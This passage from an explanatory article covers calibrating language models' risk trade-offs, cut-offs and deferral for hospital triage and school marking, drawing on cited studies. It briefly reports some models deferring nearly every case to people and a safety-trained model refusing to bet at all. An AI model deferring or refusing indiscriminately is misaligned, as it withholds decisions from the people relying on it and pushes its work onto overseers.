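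Steering was less reliable in the diagnosis study from May, in which models could also defer. Yamin and colleagues stated a set of costs, inferred the costs the model then followed, and measured how far it had moved from its default towards the target. GPT-5 moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 did so more often than GPT-5 at either reasoning level. Among moves in the right direction, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to stop short, Llama 4 Scout to overshoot, and GPT-5 with high reasoning to land close to the target. Models moved in the wrong direction more often on the ratio of false negatives to false positives, which a triage service most needs to control, than on the relative cost of deferring.

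"Close to the target" was a generous standard, met by covering between 80% and 120% of the distance from the starting ratio to the target on a logarithmic scale. A model that started at 2:1 with a target of 8:1 would qualify anywhere from about 6:1 to 10.6:1, which puts its threshold between roughly 14% and 9%. The published wrong-way shares may sound worse than they are, because they count every move in the wrong direction equally, whatever its size. A model that starts at 9:1, is instructed to use 10:1 and lands at 8:1 has moved the wrong way, but its threshold has risen only from 10% to 11%. One that goes from 3:1 to 1:1 under the same instruction has doubled its threshold, from 25% to 50%.

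The triage study used newer models and offered only two options, and either difference could explain its better results. In both studies, a hospital would have had to measure the ratio again after writing the prompt. In the diagnosis study, the reduction in serious errors after prompting correlated at 0.91 with the reduction predicted from the ratio the model had adopted, but at only 0.56 with the reduction predicted from the ratio in the prompt. Most of the shortfall in error reduction therefore came from models only partly adopting the stated ratio.

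Pasting an estimate from a hospital's conventional risk calculator into the prompt can change the model's trade-off, as can showing the model its own earlier estimate. When GPT-5 at high reasoning was given the true probability of disease, a single trade-off explained 99.2% of its decisions, up from 74.6%. But that trade-off had shifted, and errors did not decrease where better probabilities alone should have reduced them most.

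### Keeping the decision outside the model

A model that follows an instruction perfectly still applies it to its own probabilities, which may be wrong. The alternative is to ask the model only for a probability, without mentioning consequences or actions, and have software refer every patient whose probability is above a cut-off. Patients with the same reported probability then get the same decision, and a manager can change the cut-off without rewriting a prompt.

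The cut-off should be set from local cases rather than directly from the action threshold formula. Suppose a hospital wants a 10:1 ratio and has reviewed 1,000 past patients to see which had emergencies. The table groups these invented patients by the model's reported probability of an emergency. The last column applies the ratio by counting 10 for each missed emergency and 1 for each unnecessary referral.

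| Reported probability | Patients | Emergencies | Total cost of referring everyone at or above this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 2 (0.5%) | 930 |
| 10% | 200 | 4 (2%) | 552 |
| 20% | 150 | 8 (5.3%) | 396 |
| 30% | 100 | 9 (9%) | 334 |
| 40% | 80 | 12 (15%) | 333 |
| 60% | 40 | 14 (35%) | 385 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 499 |

At 10:1, the formula gives a threshold of 9.1%. This model exaggerates risk. Patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of an emergency really have a 9% chance, so the cut-off should be near 30%. If the hospital applied 9% to the reported figures, it would refer 600 patients instead of 250. That would catch 12 more emergencies but add 338 unnecessary referrals, about 28 for each extra emergency, when the hospital had decided to accept at most ten. With a model that understates risk, the cut-off would have to be lower than 9%.

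Yamin and colleagues propose this procedure for hospitals, and say that a modest sample of reviewed cases is enough. They also note that hospitals can put the chosen cut-off back into the prompt as a ratio. A cut-off of 30% corresponds to 2.3:1, so a hospital would have to write 2.3:1 in this model's prompt to get the behaviour it means by 10:1. Anyone who read only the prompt would conclude that the hospital cared rather little about missed emergencies, so the hospital should record both ratios and why they differ.

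How small the sample can be depends on how many emergencies it contains. Nine emergencies among 100 patients are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 16%, so the table can't show whether 30% or 40% is the better cut-off. The two cut-offs give almost the same total here, though the choice between them decides where 100 patients go. Reviewing more cases near the likely cut-off helps more than reviewing obvious ones.

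The method works only while the model still ranks patients well and a reported 30% still means the same thing. Two ordinary events can change what that figure means.

A change in the patients can alter the trade-off at a given cut-off. If the hospital uses the same system for a telephone line, the callers may be healthier than the people who walk into its emergency department. Perhaps only 3% of the callers to whom the model gives a 30% chance of an emergency actually have one. Near the cut-off, the line would then send in about 32 people unnecessarily for each emergency it caught.

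The other is a change in the model. Suppose the vendor releases a version with perfectly calibrated probabilities. It reports 9% for the patients whom the old version put at 30%, so under the old cut-off they now stay at home, along with everyone else whose true risk is below 30%. The improvement in the model would have changed the hospital's trade-off to 2.3:1. A hospital that relies on a cut-off needs to keep the model version fixed or choose the cut-off again with every update.

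A cut-off also works only if the model's probabilities distinguish between patients near it. Weaker models in the triage study gave estimates within a narrow range. If a model gives half of all patients a probability of 20%, no cut-off can refer some of them and keep the rest at home. A model's answers about the same patient also vary, so a decision based on a single answer depends partly on chance for patients near the cut-off. Averaging several answers reduces this problem and costs little.

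The model may still have to write the message that the patient reads. If it writes the message before the software applies the cut-off, it may recommend a doctor's appointment to someone the software refers to hospital. The model should receive the decision first and then explain it.

### Training on examples of the right choice

Putting examples of good decisions in the prompt failed to teach models an attitude to risk in the one test covered here. Wang and colleagues created imaginary decision-makers with known attitudes to risk, such as one who weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. They showed their small models up to 40 of a decision-maker's choices between lotteries and asked them to choose in the same way. More examples did not bring the models' choices closer to the decision-maker's.

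Changing the models' weights worked much better. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to make the target's choice, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which also uses the rejected option and trains the model to favour the chosen one over it. Across six models and six targets, supervised fine-tuning matched between 58% and 97% of the target's choices in new lotteries, and DPO matched between 85% and 98%. DPO did better in 32 of the 36 combinations. Guessing would match half, and even the formulas that produced the choices predicted only 94% to 99.9% of them, because the researchers had built in some randomness. The trained models also did fairly well on lotteries with four options.

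The researchers used a questionnaire to compare versions trained to different levels of risk aversion. It covered financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks. The versions differed clearly on the financial questions but much less on the others, so training on lotteries would be a poor way to set how readily a model sends people to hospital. A hospital would have to train the model on medical decisions labelled according to its chosen ratio, and train another version if it wanted a different ratio for busy days.

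### Steering internal activity

With an open model, researchers can also alter the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, without changing its weights. They add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, that pushes the output towards some behaviour. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) found such vectors by relating models' behaviour in risky choices to their internal activity, and report that adding them reliably shifted the outputs in the intended direction.

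Research on steering other behaviours gives some reason for caution. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. Extreme strengths affected them but also changed the meaning of the output. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), common steering methods reduced the performance of Llama 3.1 8B on other tasks by 50% to 75%. A newer method kept more than 95% of the steering effect and held the loss below 10%, so most of this loss may be avoidable.

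The strength of a vector also doesn't translate directly into a cost ratio, so someone who doubled it would have to measure the model's decisions again to learn whether the ratio had gone from 3:1 to 5:1 or to 50:1. Clinics and colleges can usually get the same control from a cut-off, so for them vectors are still mainly a research method.

### Training a model to use whatever costs it receives

Some clinics and colleges can't send records to an outside company, so they run a small model on their own computers. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether such models can learn to apply any trade-off stated in a request, so that one trained model could serve many settings. They used Gemma 4 in its E2B, E4B and 12B sizes, and Qwen3.5 with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters.

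The cases came from 20 public datasets, ten from each, in areas such as medicine, education, finance and equipment failure. In one case, an academic adviser decides whether to support a 27-year-old student who has no scholarship and has passed none of nine courses in two semesters. Unnecessary support costs 100 and missing a dropout costs 1,000. At this 10:1 ratio, the adviser should offer support if the chance of dropping out is above 9.1%. The model first estimated that chance without the costs. In a new conversation, it received the same student's details with the costs, and gave both a probability and a decision.

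Each case appeared with five cost ratios, from 1:10 to 10:1, and in eight wordings that all led to the same threshold for a given ratio. One wording describes support that costs 100 and averts a loss of 1,100. Another offers a choice between paying 100 for certain and paying 1,100 only if the student drops out. Both give a threshold of 100/1,100, or 9.1%, but a model has to work it out from different descriptions.

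Before training, when the models had to answer without reasoning first, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted their own probability estimates. A model might give the student a 40% chance of dropping out and then decide against support in the same answer, even though the costs justified support at any probability above 9.1%. The larger models were hardly better than the smaller ones. Adding the costs also shifted the probability estimates by about 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain, although nothing about the student had changed.

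Letting the models reason step by step solved much of the problem for three of them without any training. The table shows how often decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same answer.

| Set-up | Contradictory decisions |
|---|---|
| Untrained, immediate answer | 25–50% |
| Untrained, step-by-step reasoning: Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B, Qwen 9B | 5–8% |
| Untrained, step-by-step reasoning: the three other models | 15–50% |
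| Trained, immediate answer, unfamiliar type of wording | 16–43% |
| Trained, step-by-step reasoning, familiar wording: Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B, Qwen 9B | Under 2% |

The researchers trained each model to repeat its own earlier probability and choose the action that followed from it. In the versions that answered immediately, the training reduced contradictions for every model in every comparison and cut the shift in probabilities to between 2 and 12 points. The decision rule carried over well to five subjects that were not in the training. For five of the six models, the error rate on these subjects was within three points of the rate on familiar subjects, and for the sixth it was lower.

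Contradictions increased when a wording was absent from the training, and more so when every wording of its type was absent, for example when a model had never seen a choice between a certain payment and an uncertain one. Three models trained to reason step by step (Gemma E4B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B) did worse on unfamiliar types than their untrained versions did with the same kind of prompt. A college that trains a small model should therefore write its requests in the form it used for training. If tutors will phrase the costs in their own ways, the training needs to include examples of those phrasings too.

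In a further test, the researchers replaced one or both costs in half of the prompts with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. For example, they might replace the cost of giving a student unneeded support with a statement that the support takes about 45 minutes. The right response to these prompts was to give a probability, say which costs were missing and make no decision. When untrained models answered immediately, they correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of prompts. Always answering that nothing was missing would have been right in half. After training, the smallest Gemma model was right in 85% and the others in at least 93%.

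Training the models to spot missing costs made them worse at making decisions. When both costs were present, the trained versions that answered immediately still contradicted their own probabilities in 12% to 27% of cases. The researchers therefore combined two trained versions of each model. One checks whether both costs are present and names any that is missing, and the other decides the complete cases. This combination gave the right response from start to finish in 88% to 99% of prompts for five of the six models. For the smallest Gemma model, it did slightly worse than a single trained version used for everything.

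Nearly every ordinary request for advice would fail the check for missing costs. The system could reasonably ask a student adviser a question in return, such as how much tutor time is available. But a patient with chest pain should not have to supply a cost ratio before getting an answer, so the service needs to choose the ratio for a patient system in advance.

The training made the models consistent but not necessarily correct. A model that wrongly gives the failing student a 2% chance of dropping out learns to repeat the 2% and withhold support. Once the probability and the ratio are known, one line of code can apply the threshold consistently. For a hospital with a fixed ratio and a single kind of decision, this is simpler than training and more reliable than any of the six trained models. Training makes more sense when each request describes the consequences of errors in text and those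 consequences vary between requests.

### Caution as a side effect of other training

Training models to be helpful, harmless and honest can also unintentionally change their attitudes to risk. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) measured the risk attitudes of 50 models with five economic tasks. Models with better safety rankings tended to be more risk-averse, but on two of the tasks for which the paper gives figures, the rankings explained less than 10% of the variation.

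To test whether ethical training affects a model's willingness to take risks, the researchers further trained GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral on 178 examples of helpful, harmless or honest answers, each paired with a bad one. They estimate that a 10% rise in a model's score on ethical questions reduced its willingness to take risks by 2% to 8%.

The effect was largest in Mistral 7B, which had started with the least of this kind of training. In one task, the model had $10 and could bet any part of it on a gamble with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. On average, the gamble gains about 15 cents per dollar bet. The researchers also told the model which attitude to adopt. The table shows its average bet.

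| Instruction | Original model | Trained for harmlessness only | Trained for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be risk-loving | $8.16 | $9.00 | $0 |
| Be risk-neutral | $7.16 | $4.39 | $0 |
| Be risk-averse | $1.78 | $0.10 | $0 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that this training makes models cautious in a way that instructions can't easily override, which fits the last column. But the version trained only for harmlessness responded to the instructions more strongly than the original did, so such training doesn't always make a model harder to steer. Training on a small, narrow set of examples may also have damaged the version that never bet. Its score on a sentiment test fell from 70% to 17%, though its score on an intelligence test barely changed. All five models are now old. In the triage study, much newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek had gone through their makers' safety training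 and still changed their trade-off when the prompt stated a ratio.

A hospital also cannot infer from these bets which way a triage model would shift. The cautious choice in an investment task is to do nothing and keep the money, whereas in triage it is usually to act by sending the patient to hospital. However, a model trained to avoid causing harm might also become reluctant to alarm people.

The same training affected the models' estimates as well as their choices. When the models forecast companies' investment from transcripts of calls with investors, light training sometimes improved the forecasts, but heavy training made them too low. If medical estimates can shift similarly, a cut-off that a hospital chose before fine-tuning its model could be wrong afterwards, even if the hospital only meant to make the model more polite.

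## When the model should pass the decision to a person

A triage model that is unsure about a patient can hand the case to a nurse instead of choosing between hospital and home. This takes up the nurse's time and leaves the patient waiting, so deferral needs its own penalty, alongside the penalties for wrongly sending a patient to hospital or home. Deferral also helps only if the nurse decides the case better than the model would have.

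### The three-way rule

Suppose an unnecessary referral has a loss of 1, a missed emergency has a loss of 10, and deferring to a person has a loss of 0.5. If a patient's chance of an emergency is p, the expected loss is 10p for keeping them at home, 1 − p for referring them and 0.5 for deferring. Deferring has a lower expected loss than keeping the patient at home when p is above 5%, and a lower one than referring when p is below 50%. The model should therefore keep the patient at home below 5%, refer them above 50% and defer in between.

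| Chance of an emergency | Cost of holding | Cost of acting | Cost of deferring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.5 | Hold |
| 20% | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 60% | 6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Act |

If a deferral costs cD, the lower limit is cD / cFN and the upper limit is 1 − cD / cFP. The limits move towards each other as cD rises, and they meet when:

cD / cFN = 1 − cD / cFP

cD = (cFP × cFN) / (cFP + cFN)

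With these costs, the middle band disappears when a deferral costs 10/11, or about 0.91. Both limits are then 9.1%, the ordinary action threshold for a 10:1 ratio. If a deferral costs more than that, the model should decide every case itself. Engineers studied deferral, known as the "reject option", long before language models existed. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites a 1970 paper on it by C. K. Chow.

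Now suppose that the 0.5 covers only time and delay, and that the nurse also makes mistakes, missing one emergency in ten and sending one in ten of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. The expected loss from deferring is then 0.5 + 0.1 × 10p + 0.1 × (1 − p), and the middle band shrinks to between about 7% and 21%. A patient with a 40% chance of an emergency should now go straight to hospital, because the expected loss is 0.96 for deferring and only 0.6 for referring.

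### Why always deferring is not neutral

A model that defers every case to a person makes no errors of its own, so its record looks perfect. But decisions are delayed, and other people have to do the work and may make mistakes. Some models in the diagnosis study by Yamin and colleagues deferred almost every time.

For the 1,000 invented patients used earlier to choose a cut-off, the three-way rule keeps 600 at home, refers 30 and defers 370, based on how often each group actually had emergencies. The total loss is 254: 60 for six missed emergencies, 9 for unnecessary referrals and 185 for deferrals. The best cut-off without deferral gave a loss of 333. Deferring all 1,000 patients would be worse than never deferring, with a loss of 500. If each deferred case takes a nurse six minutes, deferring everyone would also take 100 hours instead of 37.

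The penalty for a deferral rises when nurses are busy. At a penalty of 0.8, the middle band runs only from 8% to 20%, and the model should defer 180 of these patients. A clinic that can handle only 180 cases could instead raise the penalty until the rule defers that many. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed budget for handling questions a model needlessly refuses is equivalent to a penalty on each such refusal.

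### Leaving the choice to the model

Telling a model how heavily its errors are penalized may not make it defer at the right times. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or decline test questions. A correct answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, answered almost every question whatever the penalty.

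The researchers then had software apply the rule to each model's stated confidence. On the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. Because the models were far too confident, all ten still scored below zero, the score for declining every question. Keeping the deferral rule outside the model helps, but someone still has to set its limits from reviewed cases. Training is another option. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that models ignored penalties in the prompt but learned to decline at different levels of risk when training penalized wrong answers.

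Newer and more accurate models aren't reliably better at choosing when to answer. Lei and colleagues tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which had no proper answer. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and declined 62% of the unanswerable ones, while Gemini 3.6 Flash correctly answered 62% and declined 92%. Gemini scored higher once the benchmark took into account how serious each error was. Switching on reasoning made all four models tested that way more accurate on answerable questions but less likely to decline unanswerable ones. But the mix of questions favours cautious models, and language models estimated how serious the errors were, so the ranking might differ in a real service.

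### Which marks a teacher should check

Marking suits deferral well, because a teacher can mark the answers on which the model has low confidence and leave it the rest. Suppose we weight the teacher's time to mark an answer at 1, the harm of wrongly withholding a mark at 20 and the harm of wrongly giving one at 5. The model should then withhold a mark without the teacher only if its confidence that the answer is wrong is at least 95%, and give one only if its confidence that the answer is right is at least 80%. Studies of automated marking generally use a single confidence threshold for both decisions, which treats the two errors as equally bad.

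Either way, the model's confidence has to indicate how likely it is to be right. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to measure confidence, using seven open models and three collections of science answers. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared the same three using gpt-oss-20b and one of those collections. The table shows the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its marks that were correct.

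| Measure of confidence | How it works | Gap in Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues | Gap in Cong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The model states how sure it is | 0.166 | 0.051 |
| Repeated sampling | The model marks the answer several times, and its confidence is the share of results that agree | 0.229 | 0.029 |
| Token probability | The software reads the probability that the model gave to its verdict | 0.235 | 0.096 |

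Token probability came last in both studies, but a different measure came first in each, most likely because Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used the raw scores, while Cong and colleagues first corrected them using answers that people had marked. Raw scores bunch near the top. In the study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, all five repeated marks agreed 89.5% of the time, although the models were right about only 70% to 79% of answers. A school without marked examples should probably start with self-reports, which also need only one request per answer. A school that has some should test both self-reports and repeated marking.

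Repeated sampling can miss a mistake that the model makes every time. *What a difference two years make* (2026) describes a 2024 trial on handwritten physics exams that accepted the AI's total if repeated scores varied little and the total was above one point. The rule accepted 212 of 252 exams. But if the software had misread a student's handwriting, every score could be based on the same misreading, and the scores could still agree closely.

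None of the three measures lets a school automate much marking to a strict standard. In the best runs by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, a model could mark only 11% to 20% of answers while getting at most 5% of those marks wrong. When the limit was 10%, the larger models using self-reports could mark an average of 31% of the answers in one short-answer collection, but only 4% of long chemistry answers. Their self-reports ranked correct marks above incorrect ones only slightly better than chance, with average AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.64.

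Combining measures works better. Cong and colleagues added the length of each answer and how consistently people had marked similar answers. Setting aside the 40% of answers with the lowest combined confidence raised accuracy from 70% on all answers to about 90% on the rest. A teacher would mark 400 of every 1,000 answers, and the number of wrong marks would fall from about 296 to 60 if the teacher made no mistakes. The teacher would mark 1.7 answers for each error avoided, which is worthwhile for most exams. But about one in ten of the unchecked marks would be wrong, which may be too many for a final exam.

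The figures for two related systems are more encouraging. In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) automated 35% to 65% of marking at what they count as expert-level agreement, which is a different standard from a 5% error rate. In a test of only 180 answers, *CHiLLER* (2026) flagged 29 (16.1%) for teachers, and these included 75% of the large marking errors.

### Passing hard answers to a larger model

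A small model can also pass hard cases to a larger, more expensive one. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026), Tyler Burleigh of the online education provider Khan Academy tested this on 2,100 decisions about whether students had shown that they understood a mathematical idea. Three experts had already judged each case. Each small model gave a verdict and the probability that the verdict was correct. The table shows agreement with the majority of the experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

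| Small and large model | Confidence needed to keep a case | Cases passed on | Agreement: small alone | Agreement: both together | Agreement: large alone | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 77% | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 80% | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Pro | 99% | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

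The Claude and GPT pairs did about as well as their larger models alone, but the Gemini pair did measurably worse. Gemini Flash-Lite gave only three different confidence values, all close to 100%, so its mistakes could not be identified well with any threshold. The thresholds also differ so much between models that a school could not reuse one model's threshold for another. Claude Haiku alone agreed with the experts about as well as the full GPT-5.4 did, so choosing a better small model may help more than adding a large one.

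A larger model doesn't fully replace a teacher. Opus's agreement with the experts was only 0.47 on the cases that Haiku handed off. Many of these cases were hard for people too. The experts had split two to one on 213 of the 2,100 decisions, and Haiku's confidence was much worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones on those decisions. If trained markers disagree, the rubric may need rewriting before anyone can say which mark is correct.

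### When too many cases reach a person

Flagging cases for review has the same problem as deferral if most of the flags are false. Millions of teachers use MagicSchool's AI tools. The company has language models check the tools' output for faults such as factual errors or mishandled student crises, and analysts then review the flags and decide whether to change the product. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that most flags came to be false alarms. A second model re-examined 140,000 flags from six months of checks and did not confirm 94% of them. One vendor upgrade cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, though the tools' answers had not become less accurate.

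The company changed 21 of its checks. It ran many of them up to five times and raised a main alert only if every run found a fault. It chose the best model for each check and rewrote many of the instructions to require a clear fault, or one that affected most of the answer, instead of a single item on a list.

| On 2,482 invented test cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real faults among them | 24 | 43 |
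| Share of flags that were real | 0.6% | 48.9% |

A stricter threshold alone would have removed false alarms but could not have found more real faults, so the increase from 24 to 43 suggests that the checks also became better at recognising faults. However, the company adjusted the checks on the same test cases, so the results may be worse on new ones. It also verified the flags more thoroughly after the changes than before.

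As a safeguard, Rohlfs and colleagues kept a separate set of 570 invented severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each check. The final versions of the checks caught all of them, but some earlier versions had missed up to a quarter of theirs. Cases on which the runs disagreed went into a lower-priority record. The severe cases were deliberately obvious, so they don't show how many moderate faults the checks now miss. If each run has an 80% chance of spotting a moderate fault, and the runs are independent, all five will spot it only 33% of the time. The researchers consider this acceptable for occasional product reviews but not for a system that must protect a student immediately.

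Reducing false alarms may not be enough to make people act on the real ones. Clinicians at Penda Health fully followed fewer than one in five red alerts, although reviewers considered nearly all of the alerts appropriate.

### What clinicians do when the model defers

Estimates of how much deferral helps usually assume that people decide the cases they receive as they would have without the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. An AI system (not a language model) scored each possible cause. For one group of clinicians, the system hid its wrong scores and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers treatment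 decisions where the system was wrong or deferred.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's wrong score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. If half of these decisions called for treatment and a miss were ten times as bad as an unneeded treatment, deferring would have done almost as much harm as showing the wrong score (about 231 units of harm per 100 decisions, compared with 233) and considerably more than using no AI (175). The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. A real system wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would choose less well.

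Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, or concentrated on the causes that still had scores. A clearer message might help, but the clinicians had already had to confirm that a deferral was not evidence for or against the condition. Misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 among those who had. This suggests practice helps, though the groups also differed in other ways.

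### What people do with wrong advice

When the model gives advice, people often correct its mistakes, but not reliably. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

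When physicians had answered correctly before seeing a wrong answer from the model, they kept their own answer 65% of the time. They kept it in 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the model's answer, and in 23 of 25 cases otherwise. The study didn't assign convincing sources at random, so physicians who already found the model's answer persuasive may also have judged its sources more favorably. Still, the results show that having people commit to an answer before they see the advice doesn't fully protect them from being misled.

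Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Those whose GPT-4o advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those with error-free advice. Consulting the model was optional, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, in which a traffic-light rating from three other models and a note on ChatGPT's usual accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points. Half of the cases contained errors, so the warnings were useful far more often than they would be in an ordinary clinic.

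The effect of wrong AI advice on clinicians varies widely between studies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions cut accuracy on mammograms from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) and corrected a wrong one after correct advice in 29. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists adopted a harmful error in only 12.

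A trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help and the notes of physicians who did not. This is evidence against physicians copying the chatbot's output wholesale, but it is also consistent with them paying little attention to the chatbot.

There is less evidence about teachers. Teachers in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) described reviewing AI marks and keeping the final decision. In interviews for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), teachers who accepted AI marking wanted a standard to check it against, while some refused it because they expected students to see it as a shortcut. When teachers in *Human or AI?* (2025) chose between unlabelled scores for ten pieces of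 work, they preferred a teaching assistant's for six and the AI's for four. These preferences and descriptions of good practice don't show how many wrong marks a teacher would catch. A school could measure this by slipping deliberately wrong AI marks into a practice set.

### Whether a person makes the model's setting unimportant

A model's risk setting still matters when a person makes the final decision, because that person may not catch all of the model's mistakes. Suppose that, out of 100 emergencies, a cautious model wrongly advises 5 patients to stay at home and a less cautious one advises 20. Suppose also that a nurse would recognise 90% of these emergencies alone, but keeps to that judgement only 65% of the time when the model's advice contradicts it. The nurse then catches about 59% of the model's misses, so about 2 patients with emergencies stay at home with the cautious model and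 8 with the less cautious one.

The setting also determines which cases a person sees. Under the three-way rule, 600 of the 1,000 invented patients stay at home without a nurse looking at their cases, and six of them have an emergency. If a nurse had to confirm every decision, those cases would be reviewed too, but that would take up the time that deferral was supposed to save, and the nurse would still see the model's advice first.

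A model's risk tolerance still matters when a person makes the final decision, unless that person corrects every mistake or ignores the model completely, in which case there is no reason to have it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes trials showing that a physician working with a model doesn't necessarily do better than the model alone. A hospital should therefore choose the model's setting based on the decisions that staff and model reach together. If nurses overrule half of the model's correct referrals, lowering its referral threshold may catch few extra emergencies, and the additional false alarms could lead nurses to overrule even more referrals.

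## Testing the setting before and during use

A hospital comparing two triage systems will probably see an accuracy figure for each, but accuracy counts missed emergencies and false alarms equally. Suppose both vendors test their models on the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have an emergency. Model A catches 95 of the emergencies and raises 200 false alarms, while model B catches 80 and raises 50. Model B looks much better because it is right about 930 patients (93%), compared with 795 (79.5%) for model A. As in Kieser and colleagues' exam example, a system that never raised an alarm would also look good, at 90%.

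### Net benefit

Net benefit is a score that takes the cost ratio into account. It is the share of patients who are true positives (emergencies that the model caught), minus the share who are false positives, with the false positives weighted according to the action threshold, p*:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p* / (1 − p*)

Here n is the number of patients. At a ratio of 10:1 the threshold is 1/11, so p* / (1 − p*) is 1/10, and ten false alarms cancel out one caught emergency. Model A scores 0.095 − 0.200 × 0.1, or 0.075. Model B scores 0.080 − 0.050 × 0.1, which is also 0.075.

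| Cost ratio | Model A | Model B | Refer everyone | Refer no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | −0.105 | 0.030 | −0.800 | 0 |
| 5:1 | 0.055 | 0.070 | −0.080 | 0 |
| 10:1 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 20:1 | 0.085 | 0.0775 | 0.055 | 0 |

Model A catches 15 more emergencies than model B but raises 150 more false alarms, or ten for each extra emergency, so the two models tie at 10:1. Model B is better at 5:1 and model A at 20:1. A score of 0.075 is worth as much as catching 75 emergencies per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Vickers and colleagues also compare models with the policies of treating everyone and treating no one. Either policy can be reasonable, so a model that scores below one of them is worse than having no model.

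The same test works in a school. For every 1,000 essays, the AI detector that Thorat and Caines tested caught 42 written by AI and wrongly flagged six by honest students at its strictest setting. If one false accusation counts as much as ten correct detections (a ratio of 1:10), the detector's net benefit is 0.042 − 0.006 × 10, or −0.018. Accusing nobody would be better, because its net benefit is zero.

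Models A and B could be one model with two different cut-offs. Before comparing models, a buyer should therefore ask each vendor to set its model to the buyer's preferred ratio and to report results at a few nearby ratios. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a study of heart patients, is a good example to show a vendor because it reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%.

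A single total of net benefit over many thresholds is less useful. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which tests screening for opioid misuse, plots net benefit for thresholds from 5% to 50% and also describes adding it up over a range. The upper half of the plotted range represents people who consider a miss less than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. A model could get the highest total by doing well at those thresholds and still be the wrong choice for a hospital that considers a miss 10 times as bad.

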